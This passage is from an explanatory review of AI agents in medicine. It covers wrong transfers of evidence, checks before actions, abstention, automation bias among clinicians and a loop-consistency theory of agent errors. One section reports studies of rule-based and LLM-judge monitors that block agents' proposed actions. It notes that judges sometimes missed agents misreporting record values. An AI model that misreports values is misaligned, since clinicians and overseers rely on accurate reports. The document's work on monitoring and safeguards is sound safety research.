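A poor first question did little damage if the model kept asking questions. For 12 of the 14 models, runs in which only the second question was useful succeeded nearly as often (within 5 percentage points) as runs that began with a useful one. Developers might therefore gain more by stopping an agent from answering too soon than by perfecting its first question.

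The medical problems come from decision trees in guidelines and textbooks, where one finding determines what to ask next. For example, the right examination for a patient with pelvic pain depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Models that asked in the wrong order gave less accurate answers, even when they eventually had every fact. Giving models the guideline's decision tree word for word raised accuracy substantially, but they still made errors.

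Huang and colleagues also explain why ordinary accuracy scores can hide the problem. In MediQ, an earlier medical test, a mid-sized model answered 60 to 70% of cases correctly from the incomplete description alone, which it could do by assuming that the patient was typical. An agent that makes this assumption will look competent in most cases but will apply the usual treatment to unusual patients, who are the most likely to need a different one.

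The test is easier than real work in one respect, because most of its problems come with a list of facts the model may request. A doctor's question has no such list, so the agent must first realise that kidney function matters. Asking also doesn't help an agent that already has the deciding fact and ignores it, like the one that recommended fludrocortisone after reading that the patient had secondary adrenal insufficiency.

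### Checks before an action takes effect

A check on the agent's proposed action might catch a wrong transfer. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave six agents paperwork about invented patients. The agents recorded who had been told about a finding, prepared notes for a tumour board (a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment) or updated a follow-up recommendation. Of the 48 scenarios, 43 also had a version in which one document contained a plausible but misleading statement. Ten of these statements came from an older examination or concerned a different finding or examination, so an agent that relied on one was applying true information to the wrong finding or examination.

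Each agent worked under three levels of protection. At the first level, the software checked only basic matters such as permissions. The second added 11 fixed rules, which checked, for example, that a cited report existed and was current. The third also had a language model, Gemma 4 31B, compare each proposed entry with the records. When a check blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could revise the action twice. The researchers counted an error as serious if it could immediately affect a patient's care.

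| Protection | Tasks with a serious error | Actions blocked | Blocks that were unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | – | – |
| Permissions and rules | 16.7% | 196 | 64% |
| Permissions, rules and a model | 13.2% | 595 | 68% |

The rules and the model together reduced serious errors by about a third, or 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5). The effect of the rules alone could be due to chance. Agents completed about as many tasks correctly as before. Over 546 tasks, the combined checks prevented serious errors in roughly 34 but made 404 unnecessary blocks, or about 12 for each task spared an error. The simulated agent tried again after each unnecessary block, but in a hospital a radiologist would have to handle some of them.

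In one case, a rule blocked a wrong transfer between two examinations of the same patient. A CT scan had revealed a blood clot in the patient's lungs, and nobody had recorded telling the doctor in charge. The day before, a radiologist had telephoned to report fluid around the lung, seen on a chest X-ray. The agent listed the fluid as "communicated" in its summary of the CT scan, which could have led staff to think that someone had passed on the CT results. The rule rejected the entry because the X-ray report belonged to a different examination.

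Rules work here because a program can compare two examination numbers. They can't catch a letter from another hospital that names the wrong side for a collapsed lung, since the letter may be genuine, current and about the right patient. Even with every check in place, 17% of the tasks with a misleading statement ended in a serious error. The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of all such tasks, including those without a serious error, and cited it in 58% of their seriously wrong statements.

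When Eminovic and colleagues replaced the Gemma checker with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents, serious errors didn't fall any further. The choice of agent made more difference than the checks did. With permissions only, the rate of serious errors ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3. Another Claude model had helped draft the scenarios, which may have favoured Claude.

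Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, reports much higher detection in a different kind of test. The study starts with 193 correct runs on a simulated record system and makes 416 faulty copies, each with one planted fault, such as a dose ten times too high. Six language models then judge whether each run is safe. A judge that flagged everything would catch every fault, so the score subtracts false alarms:

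$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of correct runs flagged}$$

Judges that saw only the agent's final answer scored about zero and flagged 56% of the correct runs. When they saw the full run, including the record system's responses, they scored 0.75 and flagged 6% of the correct runs. The record system's responses made a large difference, but adding the agent's reasoning didn't improve the overall score and made the judges worse at noticing when the agent misreported a value. In a review of 40 "safe" verdicts, nine of the judges' explanations acknowledged that a reported value contradicted the record.

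The planted fault most like a wrong transfer is an order that conflicts with a test result, such as potassium for a patient whose level is too high to need it. On average, the judges caught 78% of these faults, and a rule-based checker caught all of them. Across all eight fault types, the checker and a majority vote of the judges together caught 97%.

This figure is weak evidence about false alarms, because Ghafouri had used the same checker to select the correct runs. False alarms matter most when faults are rare. If one run in a hundred contained a fault, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct.

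The planted faults are also easier to detect than most wrong transfers, because each contradicts the record, the task or a known rule. A trial of younger patients may not apply to an older patient, but nothing in the older patient's record contradicts it. The radiology agents' mistakes were supported by plausible documents, so the reduction of a third probably better indicates what such checks can do. Medea's context check is closer to what is needed to catch a wrong transfer, but its separate effect is unknown.

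### Declining to answer

An agent that can't establish whether a finding applies can abstain. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{answers given}}{\text{questions asked}}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers given}}{\text{answers given}}$$

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. It could instead decline the 25 it is least confident about. If 12 of those would have been wrong, it gives 8 wrong answers out of 75.

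| What the agent declines | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 20 | 20% |
| The 25 least confident answers | 75% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 25 answers at random | 75% | 15 (on average) | 20% |

The last row shows that declining lowers the risk only if the agent's confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. The risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every level of coverage. With a good measure of confidence, the risk falls steadily as the agent declines more. However, the agent in the example also withholds 13 correct answers. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least slightly more harm than a right one does good, as it often will in medicine.

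How much an agent reduces errors by declining uncertain cases can depend heavily on how it measures confidence. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), the best method had an error rate of 21% when it answered every case and 13% when it answered only the 80% it was most confident about. Another method, which measured confidence by how consistently the model answered a repeated question, had an error rate of 40% on the 80% of cases it answered. Its error rate rose and fell erratically as it answered fewer cases, so declining removed about as many correct answers as errors.

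Abstention can work on unfamiliar cases too. *Calibrated Abstention for Reliable TCR--pMHC Binding Prediction under Epitope Shift* (2026) tests a model that predicts whether a T cell's receptor will bind to a given molecular fragment. On fragments absent from its training data, withholding a fifth of its predictions roughly halved the false-positive rate. The model makes only one kind of prediction, a much narrower job than an agent's.

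An agent's confidence can be accurate in one setting and badly wrong in another. Suppose that in one clinic, nine in ten patients with fatigue and high renin have primary adrenal insufficiency. An agent tuned on that clinic's records makes the diagnosis with 90% confidence, and its developer lets it answer whenever its confidence is at least 90%. In a second clinic, many patients take drugs that raise renin, and only half of those with fatigue and high renin have the condition. The agent is still 90% confident, so it answers and is wrong for half of these patients.

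*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found the same effect when questions became harder. A confidence threshold set on easy questions was supposed to keep the risk below a chosen limit, but on hard questions the risk for one model was 23%, well above that limit. A threshold set on hard questions was too strict for easy ones and made the model decline them all, although a threshold set on easy questions would have let it answer every one with a risk below 1%.

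An acceptable average can also hide a failure in one group of patients. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) examines a method that lists the outcomes it can't rule out for each intensive care patient, which may be survival, death or both. When the researchers calibrated it separately for survivors and deaths, it missed nearly all deaths among patients with a low predicted risk. It listed death as possible for none of those who died in one database and 1.5% in the other. Calibrating by predicted risk as well raised these figures to 92% and 89%. But some of the groups used for that calibration had as few as 11 patients, and a small hospital might have even fewer.

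Wrong transfers are hard to prevent through abstention because the agent may have good reason to be confident in its source. In silent coarsening, for example, it may report high confidence in a precise figure that describes the wrong group of cells. Mishra proposes that the agent instead decide whether to abstain by checking whether comparisons between several settings still agree when they form a loop.

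### Human review and automation bias

Hospitals and banks often rely on a person to catch errors the software misses. The main threat to this safeguard is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 doctors on multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each doctor answered alone, then saw an answer from an agent called CORA with passages from the sources it cited. The doctors judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

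Citations were a risk when the doctor was right and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought none of the citations supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when at least one seemed to. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it.

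Checking citations can miss wrong transfers, because the citations are usually genuine. If an agent recommends a drug for a 78-year-old and cites a trial in which it worked, a doctor who opens the trial will confirm this. The doctor will notice the mistake only by also checking whether people that age took part.

Wrong AI advice can mislead even doctors who have had training on AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult ChatGPT about six invented patients. Doctors randomly assigned to receive advice with deliberate errors did significantly worse.

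Experience partly protects against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

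Studies of pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, found much less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases, and the pathologists were often reluctant to change their minds even when the system was right. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, though it seemed to make it more severe. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Adopting the wrong output harmed accuracy in 12 of those 120, or one in ten.

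A pathologist can compare an AI's suggestion directly with the tissue on the screen. But evidence that a transfer is wrong is often in another document, such as the trial's table of participants, and takes time to look up. That extra work may make people less likely to correct a wrong transfer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so required more effort.

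Adding a doctor doesn't guarantee a better decision than the AI would have reached alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomized trials of doctors using language models, including one from 2026 in which AI improved the doctors' diagnoses but the doctors and AI together weren't clearly better than the AI by itself. A doctor may be more useful as a reviewer if the agent shows the trial's age range and exclusions beside the patient's own details, so that the doctor can spot a mismatch without searching for it, though none of these studies tested that design.

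## Can checks at each step catch every wrong transfer?

Human reviewers and software usually check an agent's work one step at a time. For example, they check whether a tool covers the right cell type, or whether a cited trial found what the agent says it found. In a preprint published in August 2026, Mishra argues that no collection of such checks can catch every wrong transfer, because some errors appear only when someone follows the evidence through several settings and back to the first.

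Suppose that researchers have compared a drug's benefit in four settings, but only two at a time (the figures are invented):

| Comparison | Change in the drug's benefit (points) |
|---|---|
| A to B | +2 |
| B to C | +1 |
| C to D | −1 |
| D to A | −1 |

An agent knows a drug's benefit in A and needs to estimate it in C, but nobody has compared the two directly. Through B, the agent adds 2 and 1 and concludes that the benefit is 3 points higher in C. Through D, it reverses the last two comparisons, adds 1 and 1, and gets 2 points. If the drug reduces events by 6 points in A, the agent therefore estimates a reduction in C of 9 points through B or 8 through D. If the side effects do harm equivalent to between 8 and 9 points, the agent recommends the drug when it goes through B but not when it goes through D. Each comparison may come from a careful study, and an agent that took only one route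 would see no sign of a problem.

The four changes around the loop add up to 2 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1. They should add up to 0, just as a walker who returns to her starting point has climbed as far as she has descended. The sum equals the difference between the two routes, 3 − 2.

A standard way to reconcile the numbers is least squares, which assigns each setting one value so that the sum of the squared adjustments is as small as possible. Here this means subtracting 0.25 from each change, leaving 1.75, 0.75, −1.25 and −1.25. These sum to 0, and the change from A to C is now 2.5 by either route. Equal adjustments are appropriate only if the four comparisons are equally precise. If the D to A comparison had three times the variance of each of the others, it would get half of the total adjustment, and the change from A to C would be about 2.67.

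The discrepancy could also be noise. If each comparison has a standard error of 0.3, the loop's sum has a standard error of 0.6, and chance alone would produce a gap of 1 or more about one time in ten. With standard errors of 0.1, chance would very rarely produce a gap that large.

### Loop inconsistency in medical research

Medical statisticians have dealt with this arithmetic for years in network meta-analysis, which combines trials of several treatments for the same condition. The network links treatments instead of settings. If some trials compare A with B and others compare B with C, adding their results gives an indirect comparison of A with C, which researchers can check against trials that compared A with C directly. *Consistency and inconsistency in network meta-analysis* (Higgins, Jackson and colleagues, 2012) uses the term "loop inconsistency" for results that don't add up around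 a loop.

They give three examples of causes. The trials of A against C may have enrolled people who couldn't safely take B. Doctors may have given B at different doses in different trials. Or the trials may come from different periods. In each case, the setting differs between comparisons. A trial that tests all three treatments can't have this problem within itself, because its three comparisons come from the same group of participants and must add up.

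Turner, Band and colleagues (2023), in *A new approach to evaluating loop inconsistency in network meta-analysis*, treat the discrepancy as a property of the whole loop. In a loop of four treatments, their model assigns a quarter of the discrepancy to each comparison, as least squares does in the ring. The data from a simple loop can't show which comparison is at fault. They also explain that a network with *k* treatments and *n* compared pairs has *n* − *k* + 1 independent loops to check, as long as every comparison appears in at least one two-treatment trial. The ring has one (4 − 4 + 1). A real network of 12 antidepressants with 42 compared pairs has 31, and they found no significant inconsistency when they tested it (p = 0.51).

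Some tests can miss a discrepancy because they average the results that disagree. Suppose a fifth study compares A with C directly and finds a change of 2.5. Side-splitting, a common method, would compare that result with the average of the two indirect routes, which is also 2.5, and show perfect agreement on A and C. *Path-Based Approach for Detecting and Assessing Inconsistency in Network Meta-Analysis* (Tahmasebi, Davies and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example in which the direct result was 2 and the two routes gave 1 and 3. Side-splitting detected no inconsistency in that comparison (p = 1), but the paper's own test, which keeps the routes separate, did (p below 0.01).

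They also tried their test on a real network of 11 treatments for depression. No trial had compared SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant, with psycho-education plus usual care, but 49 routes through other treatments connected the two, and 11 of those routes were independent. The odds ratios from the independent routes ranged from about 0.9, almost no difference, to 4.5, a very large one. The test still found no significant inconsistency (p = 0.49), because the routes were so imprecise that chance could explain the spread. In a sparse network, a non-significant result is therefore only weak evidence that the routes agree.

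Veroniki, Tsokani and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of evidence of inconsistency and its association with network structural characteristics*, tested 201 published networks of randomized trials. They found evidence of inconsistency in 14% at the usual 0.05 threshold, where chance would produce 5%. Because the test misses many real cases, they estimate that 12% to 20% of the networks were truly inconsistent. Their earlier work found inconsistency in about one loop in ten. These rates describe treatments in trials, and nobody has measured a comparable rate for the chains of settings an agent might build.

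In *Characteristics of Networks of Interventions*, a survey of networks published up to the end of 2012, 67 of 151 networks (44%) reported no check for inconsistency. Veroniki and colleagues report that the share of network meta-analyses using appropriate tests rose from 14% in 2006 to 74% in 2015.

The statisticians' methods already include a check on whole loops. Higgins and colleagues proposed the design-by-treatment interaction model, which lets a treatment's effect vary with the set of treatments that a trial compared. Jackson, Boddington and White (2015), in *The design‐by‐treatment interaction model*, proved that this model contains every possible model of loop inconsistency. Mishra applies the existing idea that loops need their own test to settings and to the checks inside AI agents, and sorts the disagreement into parts that call for different remedies.

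### Three parts of a disagreement

The sorting method comes from Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, who used it to rank items such as films from incomplete pairwise comparisons. Let *X* be the measured change from setting *i* to setting *j*. Any set of measured changes splits in exactly one way into three parts:

$$X_{ij} = \underbrace{(s_j - s_i)}_{\text{gradient}} + \underbrace{c_{ij}}_{\text{curl}} + \underbrace{h_{ij}}_{\text{harmonic}}$$

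The gradient is the part we can explain by giving each setting a single value *s*, and it sums to zero around every loop. The curl is disagreement within triangles, groups of three settings that researchers have examined together. The harmonic part sums to zero around every triangle but not around at least one other loop.

The gradient is the ring's four adjusted changes. The ring has no triangles, so it has no curl, and the 0.25 that least squares removed from each comparison is the harmonic part.

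Mishra pairs each part with a remedy:

| Part | What it means | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The settings differ by consistent amounts | Adjust for the difference and go ahead |
| Curl | The results for three settings don't add up | Measure those three again |
| Harmonic | The triangles add up but another loop doesn't | Divide the settings more finely, for example by age |

The proof that local checks miss the harmonic part is short. A consistency check, as Mishra defines it, looks at one comparison or one triangle and asks whether the numbers there could fit together. A single comparison always passes, because some pair of values will produce a change of +2 or any other number. For a triangle, the check depends on the sum of the three changes. Adding a harmonic part leaves that sum as it was:

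$$(X_{ij}+h_{ij})+(X_{jk}+h_{jk})+(X_{ki}+h_{ki}) = X_{ij}+X_{jk}+X_{ki}$$

Each check, and any combination of checks, therefore gives the same result whether or not the harmonic part is present. Running more checks, or giving them to a better language model, doesn't help, because detecting the harmonic part requires summing around a whole loop.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with six items in which every triangle adds up, but the loop through all six doesn't. They also show that if researchers have compared every pair and every triangle adds up, every longer loop must add up too. In the ring, a direct comparison of A with C would create two triangles. If it gave +2.5, the triangle A–B–C would sum to 2 + 1 − 2.5, or 0.5, and the triangle A–C–D to 2.5 − 1 − 1, also 0.5. A triangle check would then find the discrepancy.

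The blind spot exists because some comparisons are missing, but making every comparison is rarely practical. Twenty settings form 190 pairs. Medea, the biological agent whose checks Mishra has in mind, was tested on 29 cell types and five diseases. Combining each cell type with each disease would give 145 settings and 10,440 pairs. Adding up the loops that already exist takes almost no work by comparison.

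### How a mixture of patients breaks a loop

Every comparison in the ring can be correct and the loop can still fail to close. Suppose that the drug's true benefit depends on age as well as setting:

| Patients | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| 65 and over | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The study that links A and B enrolled only people under 65, so it found a change of +2. The study that links D and A enrolled only older people and found a change of −1. The other two changes in the ring, +1 from B to C and −1 from C to D, are the same at every age, so it doesn't matter whom those studies enrolled.

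The route through B gives a change from A to C of 3 points, which is correct for younger patients, and the route through D gives 2, which is correct for older ones. The least-squares answer, 2.5, is wrong for both groups. It is the correct average only for certain mixes of ages, such as when half the patients in both A and C are under 65. Larger studies with the same age limits would make both estimates more precise but leave the 1-point gap. Dividing the evidence by age resolves the conflict because each age group then has a valid route.

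In general, a study that links two settings measures

$$X_{ij} = \sum_g w_{ij,g}\,(\theta_{j,g}-\theta_{i,g})$$

where *θ* is the true effect in a setting for patient group *g*, and *w* is that group's share of the people in the study. If the difference between the two settings is the same in every group, the shares don't matter and all the loops close. In Mishra's simulation of this mechanism, the harmonic part was then zero apart from the computer's rounding error, and it grew as the groups diverged.

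Age can keep the loop from closing only if it changes the differences between settings and the linking studies enrol different mixtures of ages. If the only effect modification were that older people gained 8 points less than younger people in all four settings, every difference between settings would be the same at both ages, and the loop would close.

### What happened in the simulations

Mishra tested the theory on 1,200 simulated problems about drugs and 1,200 about credit. The "agents" are rules for combining numbers, with no language model. One rule ignores the setting and averages everything. Another follows a single chain of comparisons, as a tool-using agent might. A third imitates a panel that debates several chains, and the fourth fits all the comparisons by least squares.

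| Rule | Mean error, drugs | Mean error, credit | Wrong direction, drugs | Wrong direction, credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the setting | 0.83 | 0.87 | 50% | 49% |
| Follow one chain | 1.82 | 1.91 | 35% | 37% |
| Panel debate | 1.18 | 1.28 | 31% | 34% |
| Least squares | 0.49 | 0.50 | 18% | 16% |

Following one chain produced more than twice the mean error of ignoring the setting. Each comparison has some error, and these errors accumulate along the chain. Mishra suggests this could help explain why real agents become unreliable on long tasks, even when they don't make anything up.

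However, the chain got the direction of the effect right about two times in three, while ignoring the setting was no better than chance. A biologist who only wants to know whether a gene's activity rises or falls might therefore prefer the chain. A lender who needs a price would do better to ignore the setting, and better still to use least squares.

Ksetra, Mishra's proposed procedure, computes the least-squares answer but withholds it when the harmonic part of the disagreement is too large. Mishra compared it with a rule that uses the same answers but withholds them when the total disagreement, curl and harmonic together, is large. When both rules answered 75% of the questions, 32.6% of Ksetra's answers for drugs were harmfully wrong (off by more than a set tolerance), compared with 35.8% for the other rule. For credit, the shares were 27.6% for Ksetra and 31.8% for the other rule. Ksetra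 also did better across the whole risk-coverage curve.

These gains are modest. Even after Ksetra declined a quarter of the questions, about three in ten of its answers were harmful. Most of the improvement over the simpler rules came from least squares, which any developer could use without adopting the theory. Mishra calculates that Ksetra would cut false leads from about 134 to 122 at a company that screens 500 drug targets a year. The financial value of this reduction depends on costs that Mishra assumed. Declining to answer brings little benefit when a wrong commitment costs no more than a right one earns.

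A separate simulation measured the harm from silent coarsening alone. The agent gave harmful answers to 9% of the questions when it coarsened 30% of them, as mentioned earlier, and to 16% when it coarsened half. Roughly three in ten substitutions therefore led to harmful answers. The rest stayed within the tolerance because the broader group happened to be similar enough.

### The correction about curl

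Mishra originally inserted a harmonic part into the simulated data and then reported that this part predicted the agents' errors. Mishra now acknowledges in the preprint that this was circular, and has added a simulation in which the loops break because studies enrol different mixtures of groups, as in the age example.

The change weakened one of the main claims. In the original simulations, the harmonic part was correlated with the error that remained after least squares (0.31 for drugs and 0.47 for credit), while the curl was not. In the new simulation, the correlations were 0.37 for the harmonic part and 0.33 for the curl. The two parts tend to rise together because both come from the same mixing of groups. The harmonic part still had some predictive value after Mishra controlled for the other two parts, but the correlation was only 0.19.

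Ksetra's gains of 3 and 4 percentage points seem to come from the original design, in which the curl and the harmonic part varied independently. If the two usually rise together, a simpler rule that declines on total disagreement might do almost as well.

Mishra now defends the separation mainly because the two parts need different remedies. Measuring the three settings again works if one study covers all three with the same mix of patients. Repeating three separate comparisons, each with its old mix, would reproduce the curl.

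### Invented markets and loan portfolios

Foreign exchange is a cleaner test than medicine, where nobody knows in advance whether the loops should close. If traders can't profit by exchanging money in a circle, each currency can be given a single value so that the logarithm of every exchange rate is the difference between two of these values. The logarithms around any loop then sum to zero. Jiang and colleagues had already used this example to show that checking triangles is enough when every pair of currencies trades.

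Mishra constructed a market of 15 currencies in which checking every available triangle of exchange rates can still miss errors. The market has 30 quoted pairs and 19 triangles, but traders can complete only 14 of the triangles at one moment because some Asian exchange rates are set at a different time of day from the matching dollar trades. That leaves five independent loops that no triangle check covers. The time gap is plausible, but Mishra calls the market a constructed illustration, and a bank would need to map its own trades before drawing any conclusion.

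The example also shows a weakness in Mishra's statistical test, which divides the harmonic part by the curl after adjusting each for the number of loops or triangles that contribute to it. The table shows how often the test reported a broken loop in 400 simulated markets of each kind.

| Errors in the market | Markets in which the test reported a broken loop |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5% |
| In triangles only | 0% |
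| In other loops only | 100% |
| In both | 6% |

When both kinds of error were present, the test missed the broken loops 94% of the time because it counted the triangle errors as noise. According to the corrected simulation, both kinds should be expected when the errors come from differences in patient mix. Mishra proposes measuring the harmonic part on its own and comparing it with resampled data, which worked well in the simulated markets. The ratio can't be calculated for the ring, which has no triangles to supply the noise estimate.

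The credit example combines five types of loan with four phases of the economy (expansion, late cycle, contraction and recovery), giving 20 settings. Mishra supposes that a bank has compared 42 pairs of these settings and examined six triples together. The pairs form 23 independent loops and the triples account for six, leaving 17 that no check on pairs or triples would cover. A bank could count these uncovered loops before examining any loans, which is probably the most practical idea in the preprint.

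Mishra then made the comparisons increasingly inconsistent and calculated the error in the bank's expected losses on $100 million of loans. A bank that followed one chain of comparisons was wrong by about $94,000 with no inconsistency and $794,000 with the most. With least squares, the error stayed near $50,000 throughout. Ksetra declined 2% of the questions when there was no inconsistency, 98% at the lowest level of inconsistency tested and all of them above that, so it was withholding answers that were as accurate as before. Mishra treats the jump as a warning that the bank's evidence doesn't fit together, and a bank might well want that warning. But if the bank had used only the answers Ksetra didn't decline, it would have had almost none once the comparisons were inconsistent.

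The example also assumes that the bank ends up in the same economic conditions it started in. If the expansion after a pandemic differs from the one before it, the changes need not sum to zero. Mishra suspects that broken loops explain why credit models so often fail at economic turning points, but offers this only as a hypothesis to test.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers checks on whether numbers fit together, but not checks on whether a particular transfer is justified. Mishra accepts that the loops close if every transfer is causally justified. In the age example, an agent that looked up who took part in the study linking A and B would find that everyone was under 65, and would know not to use the result for a 78-year-old without having to go round the ring. The consistency checks that Mishra describes therefore can't catch every wrong transfer, but a step-by-step check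 of the conditions for transportability could catch those they miss.

That stronger check is impossible when the studies didn't record a characteristic that changes the effect. A loop that fails to close may then be the only available sign that an unrecorded characteristic matters. Researchers can't identify the characteristic from this sign alone, but they can use it to decide where to start looking.

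A loop can close even when values in it are wrong, so closing proves much less than failing to close. Suppose that an agent looking for a drug target uses CD4 T cells in general wherever the question requires naive ones, and that this makes the value for that cell type 1.6 too high. Every comparison leading to that cell type is then 1.6 too high and every comparison leading away from it is 1.6 too low, so the errors cancel around any loop. The loop test therefore can't detect when an agent consistently substitutes a broader category without saying so.

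The checks would also pass an agent that wrongly applied the trial's average to the clinic in the heart drug example from the opening section. The drug reduced events by 8.4 points in the trial and by 4.4 in the clinic, where patients were older. It works equally well in both places for people of the same age, so a study that compared the two places using the same mixture of ages would find no difference, and any loop built from such studies would close.

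Missing evidence makes errors harder to detect, because a loop can be tested only if someone has measured every comparison in it. In a simulated network of 25 settings with 21 loops that triangle checks couldn't cover, removing 40% of the comparisons reduced that number to about nine on average. The evidence then looks more consistent because there is less of it. Mishra's method also doesn't handle errors shared by several comparisons, which could arise whenever an agent uses the same database more than once.

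It's also unclear how often real agents make this kind of error. The agent that recommended fludrocortisone for the wrong form of adrenal insufficiency made its mistake in one step, and so did the radiology agent that attached a telephone call about an X-ray to a CT scan. A loop test would have caught neither mistake. The simulated panel is also only a model of Medea. It combines numerical estimates from different chains, while Medea's panel weighs written arguments, so the simulation's large errors don't show how accurate Medea is.

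### Two tests on real data

The preprint contains no real data and has a single author. Nobody appears to have published a reply or replication by early October 2026, about two months after it came out. Mishra proposes two tests that would need no new experiments.

One possible study would reanalyse published network meta-analyses. A researcher would apply Mishra's test to the printed effects and standard errors, allowing for unequal precision, and compare the results with those of the original side-splitting tests. This would take little work, but side-splitting is a weak comparison because it can average away a discrepancy. The design-by-treatment model would be a fairer comparison because it already covers every loop. Mishra's ratio also needs triangles to estimate the noise, which could cause difficulty because a trial of three treatments closes its own triangle automatically. Even a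 clear success would show only that the statistics work for treatments, not whether agents go wrong when they chain settings together.

The other test would use Medea's cell types and diseases. A researcher would build a network of these settings and calculate the differences between them with two of Medea's tools, PINNACLE and TranscriptFormer. The researcher would then check whether a large harmonic part predicts which questions divide the panel and which confident answers are wrong. Mishra writes that the theory is wrong in the way that matters if the harmonic part fails to predict the panel's disagreements in real runs.

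In that test, the differences between cell types would have to come from separate measurements. If a tool gives each cell type one value and the researcher subtracts one from another, every loop will close by arithmetic, whatever the biology. Panel disagreement is also an imperfect target, because the panellists may share errors.

Mishra also predicts that a rule based on the harmonic part would decline more often than GPT-4o alone (1.8% of analyses) and less often than Medea's literature module (79.1%). Almost any rule would fall in a range that wide. A much more informative test would have Ksetra and a rule based on total disagreement decline the same number of questions, then count the wrong genes each accepted.

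## What must be shown before a system is used in a new setting?

In Utah's prescription pilot, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI system works alone. Many clinical researchers recommend two earlier steps in which the system can't affect patients. The hospital first runs the system on its own old records. It then runs a silent trial, in which the system processes current patients' records but staff never see the output. If the results are good, staff start using the system under supervision, and the hospital monitors it for as long as it is in use.

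### From old records to current patients

The test on old records is quick, because the hospital already knows what happened to the patients. It can show that a risk score is too high for local patients, or that the system needs a blood test the hospital rarely does. But old records can also make a system look more accurate than it is. If a doctor confirmed a diagnosis on the third day and the file doesn't show when, a system that reads the diagnosis in the file will seem to have predicted it on the first day.

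A silent trial avoids this problem because the model makes its predictions before the outcomes are known. *The silent trial* (Kwong et al., 2022) describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. Its c-statistic was 0.90 in earlier testing but 0.50, no better than chance, in the first silent trial. No doctor saw the predictions, so the bad ones harmed nobody. The infants' ages and the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted, and the scans came in a different format. After the researchers corrected for these changes, the model scored 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of silent data.

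The main difficulty is collecting enough cases. Suppose a silent trial covers 400 patients over three months, 20 of them develop a complication, and the system detects 16 of those. Its measured detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 92%. Narrowing the interval to about 5 percentage points either side would take roughly 250 complications, or three years at the same hospital, and the developer would probably have replaced the underlying model by then.

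Agents are harder to test in a silent trial than risk scores are. A risk score is complete once the system has calculated it, but an agent may order a blood test and choose a drug based on the result. In a silent trial nobody carries out the order, so the agent never gets the result and the trial can't test its choice of drug. A simulated record system can supply a result, but both the result and the patient are invented.

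Supervised use fills some of these gaps. It also shows how staff respond to the system's advice, which they don't see in a silent trial. The hospital has to log when staff accept, change or reject a recommendation, and compare those decisions with what happened to patients. It should keep doing this as part of monitoring, and restart testing when something important changes, such as the patients, the laboratory's equipment or the developer's model.

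Few medical agents have been tested prospectively in real clinical work. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) provisionally included 557 studies in *Agentic AI in medicine* and found that most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old datasets and small expert reviews. They call for prospective clinical tests. Another recent review of healthcare agents found only seven eligible studies, so the count depends heavily on what qualifies as an agent.

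### One general model or many local ones

Researchers disagree about whether developers should aim for a system that works in every hospital or expect each hospital to train or adapt its own. Lee, In and colleagues (2026) favor the local approach in *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*. They reviewed 59 publications on models that predict lung and breathing problems around the time of surgery. Only nine had tested a model on data from an independent institution.

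Hospitals record some of the inputs to these models inconsistently, including blood loss and lung function tests. They also define the outcome differently. In studies of low blood oxygen, the threshold ranged from below 90% to below 95%. A model that predicts drops below 95% would raise many unwanted alarms in a hospital that acts only on drops below 90%. Patients under sedation, who still breathe for themselves, may need a separate model from patients under general anaesthesia.

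Lee and colleagues conclude that local development and adaptation will reach patients sooner than one model for everyone. Their evidence only partly supports this. Fifty publications lack an outside test, so nobody knows how well their models would work in other settings, and some might do well. One of the blood-oxygen models did perform well on outside data.

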